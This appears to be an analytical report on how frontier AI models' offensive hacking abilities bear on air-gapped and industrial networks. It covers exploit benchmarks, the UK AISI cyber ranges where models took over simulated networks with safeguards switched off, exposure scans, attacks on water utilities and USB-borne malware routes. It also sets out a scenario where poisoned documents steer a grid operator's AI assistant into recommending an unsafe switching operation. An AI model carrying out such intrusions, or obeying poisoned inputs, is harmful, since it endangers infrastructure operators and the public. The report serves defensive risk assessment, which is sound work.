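The security company Irregular tested Astra on a wider range of products. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, a set of 226 tasks on real, current software and hardware in which nobody has planted a flaw for the model to find. Astra solved 86 tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular had sorted the tasks by predicted difficulty:

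| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra did better on the hard tasks than on the medium ones, which suggests that people are not very good at predicting which tasks will be difficult for a model. One of its zero-days, in a widely used database, let an attacker who could reach the server over a network run commands on it. Another let a phone app with permission only to read text messages change or delete them. A third was in a browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off the sandbox.

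In the seven Elite tasks, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, meaning one with all its protections in place. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's own test, in which Astra defeated the official release of a browser. The difference may be due to effort, since OpenAI let up to 64 agents work for more than a day, and Irregular does not say how long its runs lasted. Irregular's targets may also have been harder to attack. The two tests suggest that the best protections still stop Astra most of the time, but that defenders can't rely on them against an attacker with enough computing power.

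Another OpenAI test is more relevant to the borders of isolated networks. The company collected 22 targets similar to software it uses internally, nearly all with previously unknown flaws. Astra broke into ten and GPT-5.6 Sol into one. Astra's successes included five of the 14 programs that interpret files and one of the three that control outgoing network traffic. Programs that inspect files entering an isolated network also have to interpret them, and may have similar flaws.

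### Which software an attacker can study

In these tests the model could crash its own copy of a program any number of times without the owners of other copies noticing. An attacker can do the same at home with any software that is for sale or free to download. Isolating a network gives no protection at this stage, because the attacker doesn't touch the network. For example, a document reader that a defence ministry runs on an isolated network is as easy to study as one that an insurance office runs.

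An attacker does not need the source code. Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview reconstruct the source code of commercial programs from their compiled versions, then search both the reconstructed code and the compiled programs for flaws. Working offline, the model found ways to crash servers remotely, take over smartphones and gain administrator rights on desktop computers.

An attacker can't buy custom classified software, and no model can search a program it doesn't have. To get a copy, the attacker would have to steal one from the developer or a contractor, or persuade an employee to hand one over. The attacker could instead probe the running system, but that requires access to the network, and every failed guess might raise an alarm.

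Keeping a program's source code secret no longer helps much once a copy of the program gets out. OpenAI tested Astra on SRE-Bench, a set of 262 finished programs, including network software and built-in device software, made from 19 private projects that the model could not have seen in training. Within four attempts, Astra correctly answered everything the test asked for 99.2 percent of the programs, compared with 68.7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test measures whether a model understands a program, which an attacker must do first, but not whether it can find a flaw.

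Developers of custom programs also commonly use public libraries for standard jobs such as encryption, and Mythos Preview found flaws in some of the most popular encryption libraries. An attacker could study those libraries without a copy of the secret program. But whether a flaw matters would depend on how the program uses the library, which the attacker would have to guess.

Even with commercial software, the attacker may not know the target's exact version and settings. Carlini and colleagues expect that some of their Linux exploits would stop working if someone rebuilt the kernel with different settings. The attacker might therefore prepare exploits for several likely versions. This used to be expensive, but at $2,000 per exploit, as in the Windows test, covering ten versions would cost about $20,000. Preparing several exploits reduces the need to know the exact software, but it doesn't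 help the attacker find the important files.

### Is Mythos unique, and does it need an expert?

More than 100 experts, led by former Facebook security head Alex Stamos, called Mythos "not uniquely good" in a letter to the Commerce Secretary and the National Cyber Director opposing the ban. According to SC Media, they argued that the restricted behavior that prompted the ban amounted to reviewing code for flaws, and that GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models and the open Chinese model Kimi had similar abilities. Many signatories regularly used other models for security checks, according to the AP's report in SecurityWeek.

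Sceptics had a good case about Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points to curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data. Its developers had already used several AI tools on the code, and Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The security company AISLE also found that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised, though recognising a flaw may be much easier than finding it if somebody has already picked out the right piece of code. Epoch AI adds that the many discoveries after April could partly reflect a sudden increase in companies' spending on searches.

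The experts' comparison was wrong about building exploits when they made it. Of the models they named, only GPT-5.5 ran its own code in Lee and Brumley's tests, and it did so with only one flaw. Epoch AI combined about 15 cybersecurity tests and estimated that Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend, plausibly three to 13, and that GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some people thought the two models were equal because they had seen results from an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

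Three months later, Astra's results showed that the experts' view now applied to exploits too. By then at least two companies had models that could build exploits against strong protections, so banning one company's models would no longer keep this ability from foreign users.

Adrian Sanabria, a security expert at the advisory firm IANS, raised a different doubt in late June. He said in IANS's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026) that Mythos needed an expert to direct it to significant flaws, and that he had seen no evidence to the contrary. But Carlini and colleagues had already provided some in April, when they described Anthropic engineers without security training who asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning. Mythos Preview also built the FreeBSD exploit without human guidance. However, specialists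 had designed the search method, and the engineers were their colleagues and hardly typical beginners.

OpenAI's September test is much stronger evidence against Sanabria's view, at least for newer models, because Astra succeeded even though the experts were forbidden to help. The experts did set up the laboratory, and they noticed that the first browser exploit worked only on a copy with missing protections. A beginner might have thought that exploit was finished and learned only after using it that it failed against the real product. On a connected network, the beginner could then go back to the model and try again, but someone attacking an air-gapped network may never learn that the exploit failed, so it still helps to have someone who knows what to check before sending it.

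## Whether AI models can take over a whole network

An exploit usually gives an attacker control of one computer, which is seldom the one that matters, so the attacker must then move through the network. In tests that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published on 1 December 2026, two OpenAI models did this without human help, taking over a well-secured simulated company in every run that finished, typically for a few hundred dollars. But the models began with a live connection to the company's network, and nobody was watching for intruders.

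### From one computer to the rest

Suppose an attacker controls a claims clerk's computer in an insurance office and wants the customers' medical records, which are on a server the clerk can't access. The attacker first has to find out which other computers are on the network, what they do, and which of them accept connections from the clerk's computer. Next the attacker needs credentials, the passwords or digital keys that let a person log in. The clerk's password won't open the records, but a technician who once repaired the computer may have left behind a password that gives more access. The attacker can use it to log in to a second computer, look for more credentials there, and repeat the process until one of the accounts opens the records.

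*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the large US government contractor Booz Allen, divides an attack into seven stages. Five come after the attacker has got in: securing a lasting foothold, obtaining credentials, gaining higher privileges, moving to other machines and achieving the objective. The objective is typically control of the domain, the central system through which an organisation manages its accounts and permissions. An attacker who controls the domain can open almost anything on the organisation's computers.

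Much of the work of taking over a network requires no new flaw. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests over the summer of 2026, in most cases through basic means such as exposed credentials. Someone who finds an exposed password can still take over a fully patched network.

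### Why testers build whole networks

Many tests of AI models use short puzzles, known as capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could solve the expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview solved 73 percent of them. But AISI points out that such puzzles test skills one at a time, while a real attack chains dozens of steps across many machines. Mahmoud Ghanem adds in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (2025) that the puzzles are unrealistic and poorly represent the monitoring that defenders do.

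A cyber range is a simulated network built for testing attack and defence. Testers set up computers with various operating systems, connect them as a company might, and add some defensive software. They give an AI model a starting point and a goal, and record how far it gets.

A model can be good at the individual steps of an attack and still fail to complete it, because each step adds another chance of failure. If an attack has 32 steps and the model has a 96 percent chance of succeeding at each, it completes the whole attack in about 27 percent of its attempts (0.96³²). At 98 percent per step, it completes 52 percent. A real model can retry a failed step or find a way around it, so its overall success rate depends less strictly on its success rate per step. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94 percent on Irregular's individual network-attack tasks but never completed AISI's hardest range. GPT-6 Astra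 scored 100 percent on the same tasks and completed the range in every run that finished.

Every range has to give the model some connection to the network it attacks, and where the testers place the model determines how much of the attack they measure. If they start it on a clerk's computer, they learn nothing about how an attacker would get that far. If the NSA's red teams did start inside the classified systems, their exercise likewise didn't test how an attacker would get in.

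### The Last Ones

AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a small company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from a first survey of the network to complete control, and AISI estimates that human experts would need about 20 hours for it. The model started with a connection to the network. The network was weakly defended, and AISI had planted a route to full control.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The Decoder reports that the model completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Results were still improving at that limit, so Mythos Preview would probably have done better with a higher one.

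A later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few attempts, the improvement from the earlier Mythos Preview's three successes to the later one's six could be luck. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them, the later one would get at least six about 18 percent of the time. Anthropic's partners received the later version, according to The Decoder, so organisations outside the company already had access to a model that could complete The Last Ones.

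### Cooling Tower

The second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system, so it is closer to a power station or a waterworks. The first version of Mythos Preview failed to complete it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the model got stuck in the ordinary office computing, not the industrial part, so the failure was only weak evidence that industrial equipment is hard for AI models to attack. The later version was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

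The model evidently had to pass through office computers to reach the controls. That route is plausible in a plant whose office and control networks are connected, but it does not exist where an air gap separates them. It is unclear whether anyone was defending the simulated plant. It is also unclear whether the model's safeguards, which make it refuse harmful requests, were on for both of these ranges. If they were, the results may understate what the model could do without them.

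Like AISI's other early ranges, Cooling Tower also had a weakness planted for the model to find. The three successes therefore show that a model can reach industrial controls when a route exists, but not how often a real plant would have one.

### Zero Energy

AISI then spent five months designing, building and securing a much harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the US security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), nobody planted a route to full control this time, so the models had to find one that the designers did not know about.

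The range simulated a company that does sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes separate sets of accounts for the general office, network management, and research. Administrators had a dedicated computer for their most sensitive work, the network signed or encrypted its internal traffic, and security software monitored individual machines for malware.

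Each model started on a computer with common security-testing tools and a network connection, but without a username or password for the company's domains. Its goal was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part. As proof, it had to recover a scrambled copy of the main administrator's password there. AISI gave the models only this goal and switched off the safeguards that normally restrict their use for hacking.

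| Model | Runs that reached the goal | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs, so its true success rate on this range is very likely above 78 percent (with 95 percent confidence), though not necessarily 100 percent.

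The models also worked in a way AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges, where a model could get further by recognising a known weakness. Here, the models formed hypotheses about the company's services, designed experiments to test them, and combined what they learned on different machines. When a tool didn't work, they repaired it or built another. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

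Constantin reports that AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. The results are most relevant to the part of that rating's definition about carrying out a whole attack, while OpenAI's own test had mainly covered the part about zero-day exploits.

### The error in the router

The models had a better starting position than AISI intended. A model was supposed to break into the company's outward-facing machines before it could reach anything behind them, but AISI had set up the range's router incorrectly. Zorz quotes the technical report's explanation that the models could skip this step by faking connections that seemed to come from inside the network. They could use these connections to reach protected internal services, including the servers that manage the company's accounts.

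Because of this, the test shows much less than it could have about whether a model can break into a network from outside, though the model must still reach its target once inside. AISI plans to test entry separately.

The error can't explain the whole result, because the models had no credentials when they reached the internal services and still had to defeat the protections there. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt, although it presumably faced the same faulty router. It is unknown whether the Astra models would have got past the outward-facing machines without the error, but GPT-6 Astra's success against software like OpenAI's own suggests that they might have in at least some runs.

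The mistake is realistic. Specialists had worked on the range for months and a government agency had helped review the design, yet a wrongly configured router still gave the models a shortcut. Companies with fewer experts and older equipment make such mistakes too. If a network relies on a router or firewall to separate it from the internet, a similar error could let an attacker in. The error could not let an attacker cross an air gap, because there is no connection to misconfigure.

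### What the simulated company lacked

Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but no security staff and no AI system responding to alarms. A real company might have noticed the attack during the 15 hours of a typical run and cut the model off. Irregular found almost no progress in models' ability to avoid detection. GPT-6 Astra scored 52 percent on evasion tasks, compared with 51 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

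AISI had also switched off a group of Windows security features because they did not work well in the simulation. The group includes Credential Guard, which makes it harder to steal login secrets from a running computer. The software dated from before September 2026, so it lacked the newest patches. A network with full protections and current software would have been harder to take over, though it is impossible to say by how much.

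Other differences made the range harder to attack than a real network. It was small and new, with no forgotten servers and no employees who might reuse a password or open a suspicious attachment, so a model had fewer places to look for a mistake. AISI also thinks that models could do better with improved supporting software, a larger budget or a human guiding them.

Another limitation AISI lists is that the simulated company ran everything on its own premises, whereas most organisations now rely on outside cloud services to manage accounts and security. This makes the test more relevant to isolated networks, because an air-gapped network can't use a cloud service on the internet to check its users' passwords and has to run its own account servers, much as the simulated company did. A ministry with a classified network may therefore have more reason to worry about the result than a company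 whose accounts are in the cloud.

### Other models and their supporting software

The ability to take over a network is spreading beyond one or two companies' models. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Booz Allen tried the models against a live network, and at first only Claude Mythos completed the attack. An inexpensive harness, which is software that lets a model use tools and keep track of its work, then closed the gap. Booz Allen concludes that testing a model on its own understates the danger. The company sells cybersecurity services and benefits from alarm, but AISI's remark about supporting software suggests the same.

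Models that anyone can download matter especially because users can remove their safeguards. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, available for download since November, with one that Anthropic released in June. The two models did about equally well on three new ranges with stronger security than the early ones, but neither completed AISI's hardest range. An attacker who relies on open models is therefore some months behind the Zero Energy results, but doesn't need OpenAI's permission or a way around its safeguards.

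Cost is unlikely to deter such an attacker. At the median of $168 per run, a hundred attempts like GPT-6.2 Astra's would cost less than $17,000. A criminal group could attack many connected companies and keep control of any networks it took over.

### The NCSC's response

A week before AISI published its results, the NCSC described a less dramatic danger. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency had seen "a marked rise" in attacks using AI since September, but that none of them exploited new weaknesses. The attackers mostly combined freely available hacking software with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. The NCSC thought this made them faster and more persistent, but gave them no ability that a typical attacker would otherwise lack.

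On 1 December the NCSC responded to Zero Energy with a more urgent message, Peter Haigh's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which argues that progress in frontier AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". It calls the result "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), and tells organisations to reassess their risk, expose less to the internet and install patches within hours.

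The two messages are compatible. The November message described what attackers were already doing, mostly with cheaper models, and the December message described what the best models could do with their safeguards off. If open models continue to catch up, attackers may have similar abilities within months, and an organisation that waits to see such attacks before acting will have little time to respond.

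The advice to expose less to the internet also partly supports isolation. If a model is likely to take over a network once it gets in, the owner gains most by making it harder to get in. Air-gapping a network reduces its exposure to the internet as far as possible, but may make it much harder to install patches within hours, because somebody has to carry them in.

### After entry to an isolated network

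The formula from the beginning shows how much these results could change the risk to an isolated network. In the invented example, the attacker's AI model always found a flaw and built an exploit, and it had a 50 percent chance of taking over the network once inside. The attack on the isolated network then succeeded one time in 400. If the model is certain to take over once inside, the chance of success doubles to one in 200. For the connected office, it doubles from one in eight to one in four. The office is still 50 times as likely to fall, because the ranges give almost no reason to change the estimated chance of reaching either network.

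Even this may overstate the danger to an air-gapped network. In Zero Energy, the model saw the result of each action and could keep revising its plan for hours. A program that arrives on a contractor's USB stick has only the instructions written into it beforehand. None of the three ranges tested whether a model can write such instructions well enough to take over a network it has never explored.

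An attacker could avoid this problem by running the model inside the isolated network. This is possible in principle with a downloadable model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the most capable models need powerful computers, which are hard to smuggle into a secure building. A disloyal employee might instead use computers already there. Organisations that install frontier models on their isolated networks for ordinary work, as the NSA had authority to do with Mythos, must therefore control who can use them and for what.

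Weaker forms of isolation may not prevent a live connection. If a control room's network lets even a little traffic through to an office network that is connected to the internet, an attacker who gets in may be able to keep a model connected to the control room from outside. The model could then explore and adapt much as it did in AISI's tests.

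## How isolated critical systems are in practice

By 2011, US government inspectors had found a link to an office network in every industrial control network they had assessed at private companies. Internet scans in 2025 and 2026 found at least tens of thousands of industrial devices that anyone could contact. Networks for secret government information are much better separated, though they still rely partly on encryption and guarded transfer points. People use the term "air gap" for many of these arrangements, but some take an attacker much more work to breach than others.

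### From no connection to a firewall

Suppose a waterworks runs its pumps from a control room. In the strictest arrangement, no cable or radio link connects the control network to anything outside, so nobody outside can send it a command or see how it responds. Engineers bring every update in and take every report out on USB sticks and laptops, which can also bring in a harmful file. Moving data by hand also takes time, which gives the staff a reason to add a connection later.

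A one-way link, or data diode, typically has a light source at one end and only a light sensor at the other, so data cannot travel back. The waterworks could point the link outward, so that head office sees the tank levels but cannot operate the pumps. A ministry might point it inward, so that its staff receive outside reports but no secrets can leave by the same route. The ministry's link could still bring in an infected document, though the attacker would get no reply through it.

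A guarded transfer point, which governments call a cross-domain solution, checks data before letting it pass in either direction. The guard may accept only certain types of file, strip out anything that could contain a program, and hold outgoing documents until a person approves them. This prevents an attacker from opening an ordinary remote session, but a harmful file that satisfies the rules still gets through. The guard's own software may also have flaws, as did the file-interpreting programs that GPT-6 Astra broke into, and an attacker could use such a flaw to get past the guard.

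A network that connects two offices in different cities may have to use telephone or fibre lines shared with other customers. A device at each end encrypts everything before it leaves the building, so eavesdroppers cannot read the traffic, and the receiving device rejects messages from anyone without the right key. But encryption does not block harmful content, so an attacker who controls a computer in one office can use the link to attack the other. Outsiders can also disrupt the network by cutting or overloading the shared line, which they cannot do to a network with no outside connection.

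A firewall lets some traffic through and blocks the rest, according to rules that the owner sets. If the waterworks allows an office computer to request readings from the control network, an attacker who takes over that computer may be able to send requests the same way and receive answers. The protection also depends on correct rules, and specialists can get them wrong, as the router error in AISI's Zero Energy range shows. A network connected through a firewall is not air-gapped, although a well-configured firewall keeps out most outsiders.

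### The American classified networks

SIPRNet is the Pentagon's main network for information classified up to "secret", and JWICS carries top-secret intelligence. Both are separate from NIPRNet, the Pentagon's unclassified network, which has controlled connections to the internet.

SIPRNet and JWICS serve users around the world, so some of their traffic must leave guarded buildings. NSA-approved devices encrypt the traffic before it leaves a protected area, and it can then travel over shared lines. The NSA also approves designs that protect classified data with two layers of commercial encryption, even on networks the government does not control. Pentagon policy also permits guarded connections between networks with different levels of secrecy.

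These networks therefore don't fully meet the strict definition of an air gap. This makes little difference to someone attacking from the internet as long as the encryption and guards work, because an outsider can't open a session with a computer inside. But the encryption devices and guards contain software, and an attacker who obtained a copy could use an AI model to search it for flaws. The public doesn't know how many guarded connections exist or exactly what they let through.

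### Are industrial systems air-gapped?

Sean McGurk, who ran the US Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity centre, gave the best-known evidence against the idea that control networks are isolated to a US House subcommittee in May 2011. He said the department had done hundreds of security assessments at private companies and had never found a control network that was separate from the company's business network. The assessors found 11 direct connections between the two networks on average, and as many as 250.

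The number of connections matters because an attacker needs to exploit only one. Suppose each has a 2 percent chance of containing a mistake an attacker could exploit, independently of the others. A company with 11 connections has a 20 percent chance of at least one such mistake, and a company with 250 has a 99 percent chance.

McGurk was describing links to business networks, so an attacker on the internet would first have to get into the business network. He did not say how many of the links had firewalls or how the department had chosen the companies. His figures are also 15 years old. They are strong evidence that isolation was rare among the companies assessed, but they don't cover classified networks or show what share of plants is isolated today.

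Two years later Eric Byres, a control engineer, called the air gap a myth in an article and in a talk that Automation World's *Unicorns & Air Gaps* (2013) summarises. He argued that a modern plant needs a steady supply of outside data, such as software updates, new control programs from consultants and recipes from the laboratory. If the owner unplugs the network cable, engineers bring the same files in on laptops and USB sticks, which are harder to supervise. He thought belief in isolation also gave manufacturers an excuse for flawed products and plant managers an excuse for weak security.

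This argument depends partly on the definition of an air gap. Byres counted a USB stick as a connection to the outside world, and by that standard hardly any useful computer is isolated. If an air gap means only that there is no network connection, a plant that uses USB sticks can still be air-gapped, and the attacker still loses the live channel. Byres also cited McGurk's figures, so the two are not independent sources. Byres was the technology chief of Tofino Security, which sold security products for industrial networks. He accepted that some very dangerous systems, probably including the controls of nuclear reactors, might be air-gapped.

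### Industrial devices on the open internet

More recent evidence comes from services that send short messages to internet addresses and record which ones reply like an industrial device. *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (Rodda and Mavroudis, 2025) used one such service, Shodan, to look for 15 common industrial communication protocols. Censys, a rival service, published its own count in *2026 State of the Internet* (2026). *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure* (Umbelino, 2026) counted the addresses that the security company Bitsight found each month. Help Net Security's *Industrial networks continue to leak onto the internet* reports a much larger figure from Palo Alto Networks, Siemens and Idaho National Laboratory.

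| Source | Period | Unit | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rodda and Mavroudis | Published August 2025 | Devices | 68,243 |
| Censys | Early 2026 | Host computers and devices | About 134,000 |
| Umbelino | 2025 | Addresses per month | About 180,000 |
| Help Net Security | 2024 | Addresses, including remote-access portals | 1.77 million |

The counts differ largely because the methods differ. When the SANS Internet Storm Center compared three services' counts of devices using Modbus, a widely used industrial protocol, Censys reported 54,770, Shodan 33,036 and Shadowserver only about 6,300. Some of the devices counted are decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, and the services don't detect all of them. A device whose address changes during the month can also be counted twice if the service counts addresses.

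All four counts include systems that few people would call critical, such as the heating controls of an office building. They also miss many systems, because a control network behind a firewall doesn't reply to a scan, even if a careless firewall rule would let an attacker in from a neighboring office network. Nobody can turn the counts into a percentage because, as Umbelino points out, the total number of industrial devices is unknown. Still, the scans prove that many devices have no effective separation. The problem isn't clearly shrinking either. Censys found about 4 percent more hosts than in 2024, and Bitsight's monthly count was roughly flat for most of 2025.

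Many of the exposed devices are also easy to attack. Rodda and Mavroudis found devices that revealed their exact software version to anyone who queried them, and some ran old versions with serious flaws that had been public for years. Modbus does not verify who is sending a command, so an attacker who can reach a controller through it may not need an exploit. Owners often protect the border of the network because replacing the equipment inside would cost too much. An attacker who gets past that border finds devices with little protection of their own.

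### Water and power

A small utility may have pumps, wells and tanks scattered over many kilometres, and a mobile-phone modem lets one technician check them all without driving to each site. About 70 percent of the hosts that Censys found were on consumer or mobile networks. Someone who discovers an exposed pump controller on such a network can often identify only the phone company, which may not be able to warn the pump's owner.

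In July 2026 attackers used such connections to tamper with water utilities' controllers. The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) warned that they were changing passwords to lock out operators and changing network addresses to disconnect the devices. Some towns had to tell residents to boil their water, and some utilities had to run equipment by hand. A notice from the FBI and EPA the same day, *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), adds that utilities reported flooding, as well as loss of pressure that can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes.

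Utilities in at least a dozen states eventually reported incidents, and the attackers targeted more than 30 municipal systems in Minnesota alone, according to Water Online's *Water Utilities Seek Resources To Combat Growing Cyberattack Threat*. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) reports that CISA counted over 100 targeted systems in July, and that the most common setup among them was a controller connected directly to a mobile modem. Neither of the July warnings mentions AI. The attackers switched on password protection in some controllers, which suggests those controllers had been running without it. An AI model's skill at finding new flaws adds little against targets like these, though a model could help an attacker work through many utilities quickly.

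Even careful operators may wrongly believe that their control networks have no outside connection. CISA warned utilities with mature security programmes to check for modems that employees, suppliers or contractors had installed without recording them.

CISA wanted the water utilities to take controllers off the open internet and put remote access behind a secure gateway, a firewall or an encrypted connection, according to Security Affairs' *CISA Warns Water Utilities*. The FBI and EPA also suggested private mobile networks, which keep a modem's traffic separate from the public internet. All of these measures are big improvements on direct exposure, but they still allow remote access, so none of them is an air gap.

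Electricity companies face a similar problem with unstaffed substations. The intended readers of a joint advisory on controller attacks from the FBI (2026) and other agencies, updated in July, include the energy sector and government facilities as well as waterworks. Umbelino found exposed devices that use IEC 104, a protocol for operating substations and circuit breakers that has no built-in way to check who sent a command. The number of these exposed devices in Lithuania rose by 107 percent in 2025. Umbelino treats that figure as a lead to investigate, because changes in scanning methods or new decoys can also raise a country's count.

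### Hospitals and government clouds

A hospital could not easily work without network connections. A scanner sends images to the patient's record, an outside laboratory sends back blood results, and a specialist may look at both from home. Manufacturers may also service machines remotely. The hospital can put its scanners on a separate part of the network and restrict who can connect to them, but the images still have to reach the doctors. An air gap around the whole hospital would stop some attacks, but it would also prevent much of the work the hospital uses its computers for.

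Armed forces also run important systems on connected platforms. The US Air Force's Cloud One combines services from Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Alphabet. It runs scores of applications, including one that collects air-defence radar data from across North America and another that tracks bombs and missiles at more than 200 locations. On 27 November 2026 Reuters reported that hackers had broken into the platform (*Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform*, The Straits Times, 2026).

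One of the news agency's anonymous sources said the intruders used a software flaw to reach the control plane, the part from which administrators manage the platform. Someone with that access could in theory check which aircraft were ready to fly, but it is unclear whether the intruders did so or stole any data. The discovery also halted updates to applications on the platform, just as the technology industry was disclosing a new batch of serious flaws.

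The Pentagon has not confirmed the breach. *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks* (Bernstein, 2026) quotes a Pentagon official as saying that the reporting was "based on leaked information that shouldn't have gone out", which sounds more like a complaint about the leak than a denial. Nobody has publicly said that the hackers used AI or reached a classified network. Cloud One uses an approach called zero trust, which checks each request instead of trusting everyone inside a protected border. This suits a platform with users in many places, but a flaw in the software that manages everything can still undermine it.

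### Unapproved AI use at utilities

Employees can also weaken the separation by taking information out. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026), a study from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, examines "shadow AI", the use of AI tools without an employer's approval. Between December 2025 and April 2026, the researchers interviewed 32 executives, managers and technical leaders at 27 Australian communications, energy and water organisations for 45 to 60 minutes each. Three researchers coded six of the interviews together to agree on an approach, then coded the rest separately and compared their interpretations.

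Interviewees at 26 of the 27 organisations said that shadow AI, the use of unapproved AI tools, was common. The other organisation had blocked such tools early. Staff, including some administrators with special access rights, mostly used public chatbots to write documents, look up regulations or get help with code. Employees had uploaded engineering drawings, spreadsheets and drafts for regulators. At one organisation, data-leak detection software raised more than 1,300 alerts within a month.

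Using a chatbot on an office computer does not connect the pumps to the internet. The interviewees reported no unapproved AI agents and no use in safety-critical systems, and one said that the organisation's sensitive systems were well locked down. But an attacker who got into an employee's chatbot account could find the engineering drawings there without touching the plant's network, and the drawings may show which controller runs which machine. One interviewee noted that people can photograph their screens, so blocking chatbots at work may not help much. People can also photograph the screen of an air-gapped computer, unless the owner bans phones from the room.

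The study is better at showing how this happens than how often. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues relied on what senior staff knew or suspected. The figure of 80 or 90 percent of people using such tools is one interviewee's estimate. They recruited through professional networks and did not try to get a representative sample. Managers may also have missed what technicians in the field were doing, or preferred not to mention it.

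Approved AI tools can create new dependencies too. Thapa and colleagues, from the same research group, describe a hypothetical grid operator with an AI assistant that reads manuals, incident reports and suppliers' notices. An attacker alters one of those documents, the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching operation, and a tired employee carries it out. The attacker has influenced the grid without connecting to its controls. A grid operator with such an assistant would have reason to check the sources of its documents as carefully as its network cables.

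### Which systems an air gap protects

Warner's critics reply that an attacker must first get onto the network. This argument is strongest for systems that give an outsider no live, two-way connection. These include computers with no network link, networks behind a properly installed one-way link, and perhaps the controls of nuclear reactors. SIPRNet and JWICS come close, provided their encryption and guards work.

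Cloud One, a typical hospital and a waterworks with a modem on its pump controller are not isolated, and an attack on any of them could do serious harm. Many industrial plants are partly isolated. Their controls may be invisible from the internet, but an attacker who first takes over the business network may find a way through to them, as Mythos Preview sometimes did on AISI's simulated industrial site. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many critical systems fall into each group. An owner who claims to have an air gap should be able to show a record of a recent physical search for forgotten cables and modems, because forgotten connections won't appear on a network diagram.

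## How attackers reach an isolated network

Attackers have got malicious software (malware) onto air-gapped networks many times, and in most known cases someone unknowingly carried it in on a USB stick. The attack need not be sophisticated. The malware that spread through the Pentagon's classified networks in 2008 was a variant of a common worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. AI probably helps attackers most with the earlier step of infecting the internet-connected computers where people load files onto their USB sticks.

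### Five routes across the gap

An employee of the waterworks might download a pump manual on an office computer, copy it to a USB stick and take the stick to the control room. If malware on the office computer has also copied itself to the stick, the employee brings in the malware too, and the attacker may be on another continent.

Maintenance equipment can carry malware in the same way. Many industrial controllers have no screen or keyboard, so engineers program them from a laptop. An engineer who looks after several plants may connect the laptop to an infected network and then to the air-gapped pumps.

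Malware can also arrive inside a supplier's product. An attacker who breaks into the company that writes the pump-control software might add malware to its next update. The update would still come from the real supplier, so the waterworks staff would not detect the malware by checking the update's source.

A harmful file might get through a guarded transfer point because of a flaw in the guard's software. Nobody has to carry anything by hand on this route, but the attacker must get the file into the stream that the guard accepts, for example by taking over an office computer that regularly sends reports across.

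The fifth route is an insider who knowingly helps the attacker, such as a disloyal employee or an agent posing as a mechanic. The first four routes don't require anyone on site to know about the attack. An insider can plug in a USB stick, start a program, carry the stolen files out and tell the attacker what went wrong. But the attacker has to find somebody with access who is willing to risk prison.

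### The 2008 infection of US military networks

In October 2008, NSA analysts found malware called Agent.btz on SIPRNet and JWICS, the Pentagon's secret and top-secret networks. A soldier, official or contractor in Afghanistan probably used a USB stick in an infected computer at an internet café and then in a classified computer, according to *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response* (Nakashima, 2011), a Washington Post report based on about two dozen interviews. The malware then copied itself onto every USB stick used in that classified computer, and those sticks spread it to other machines.

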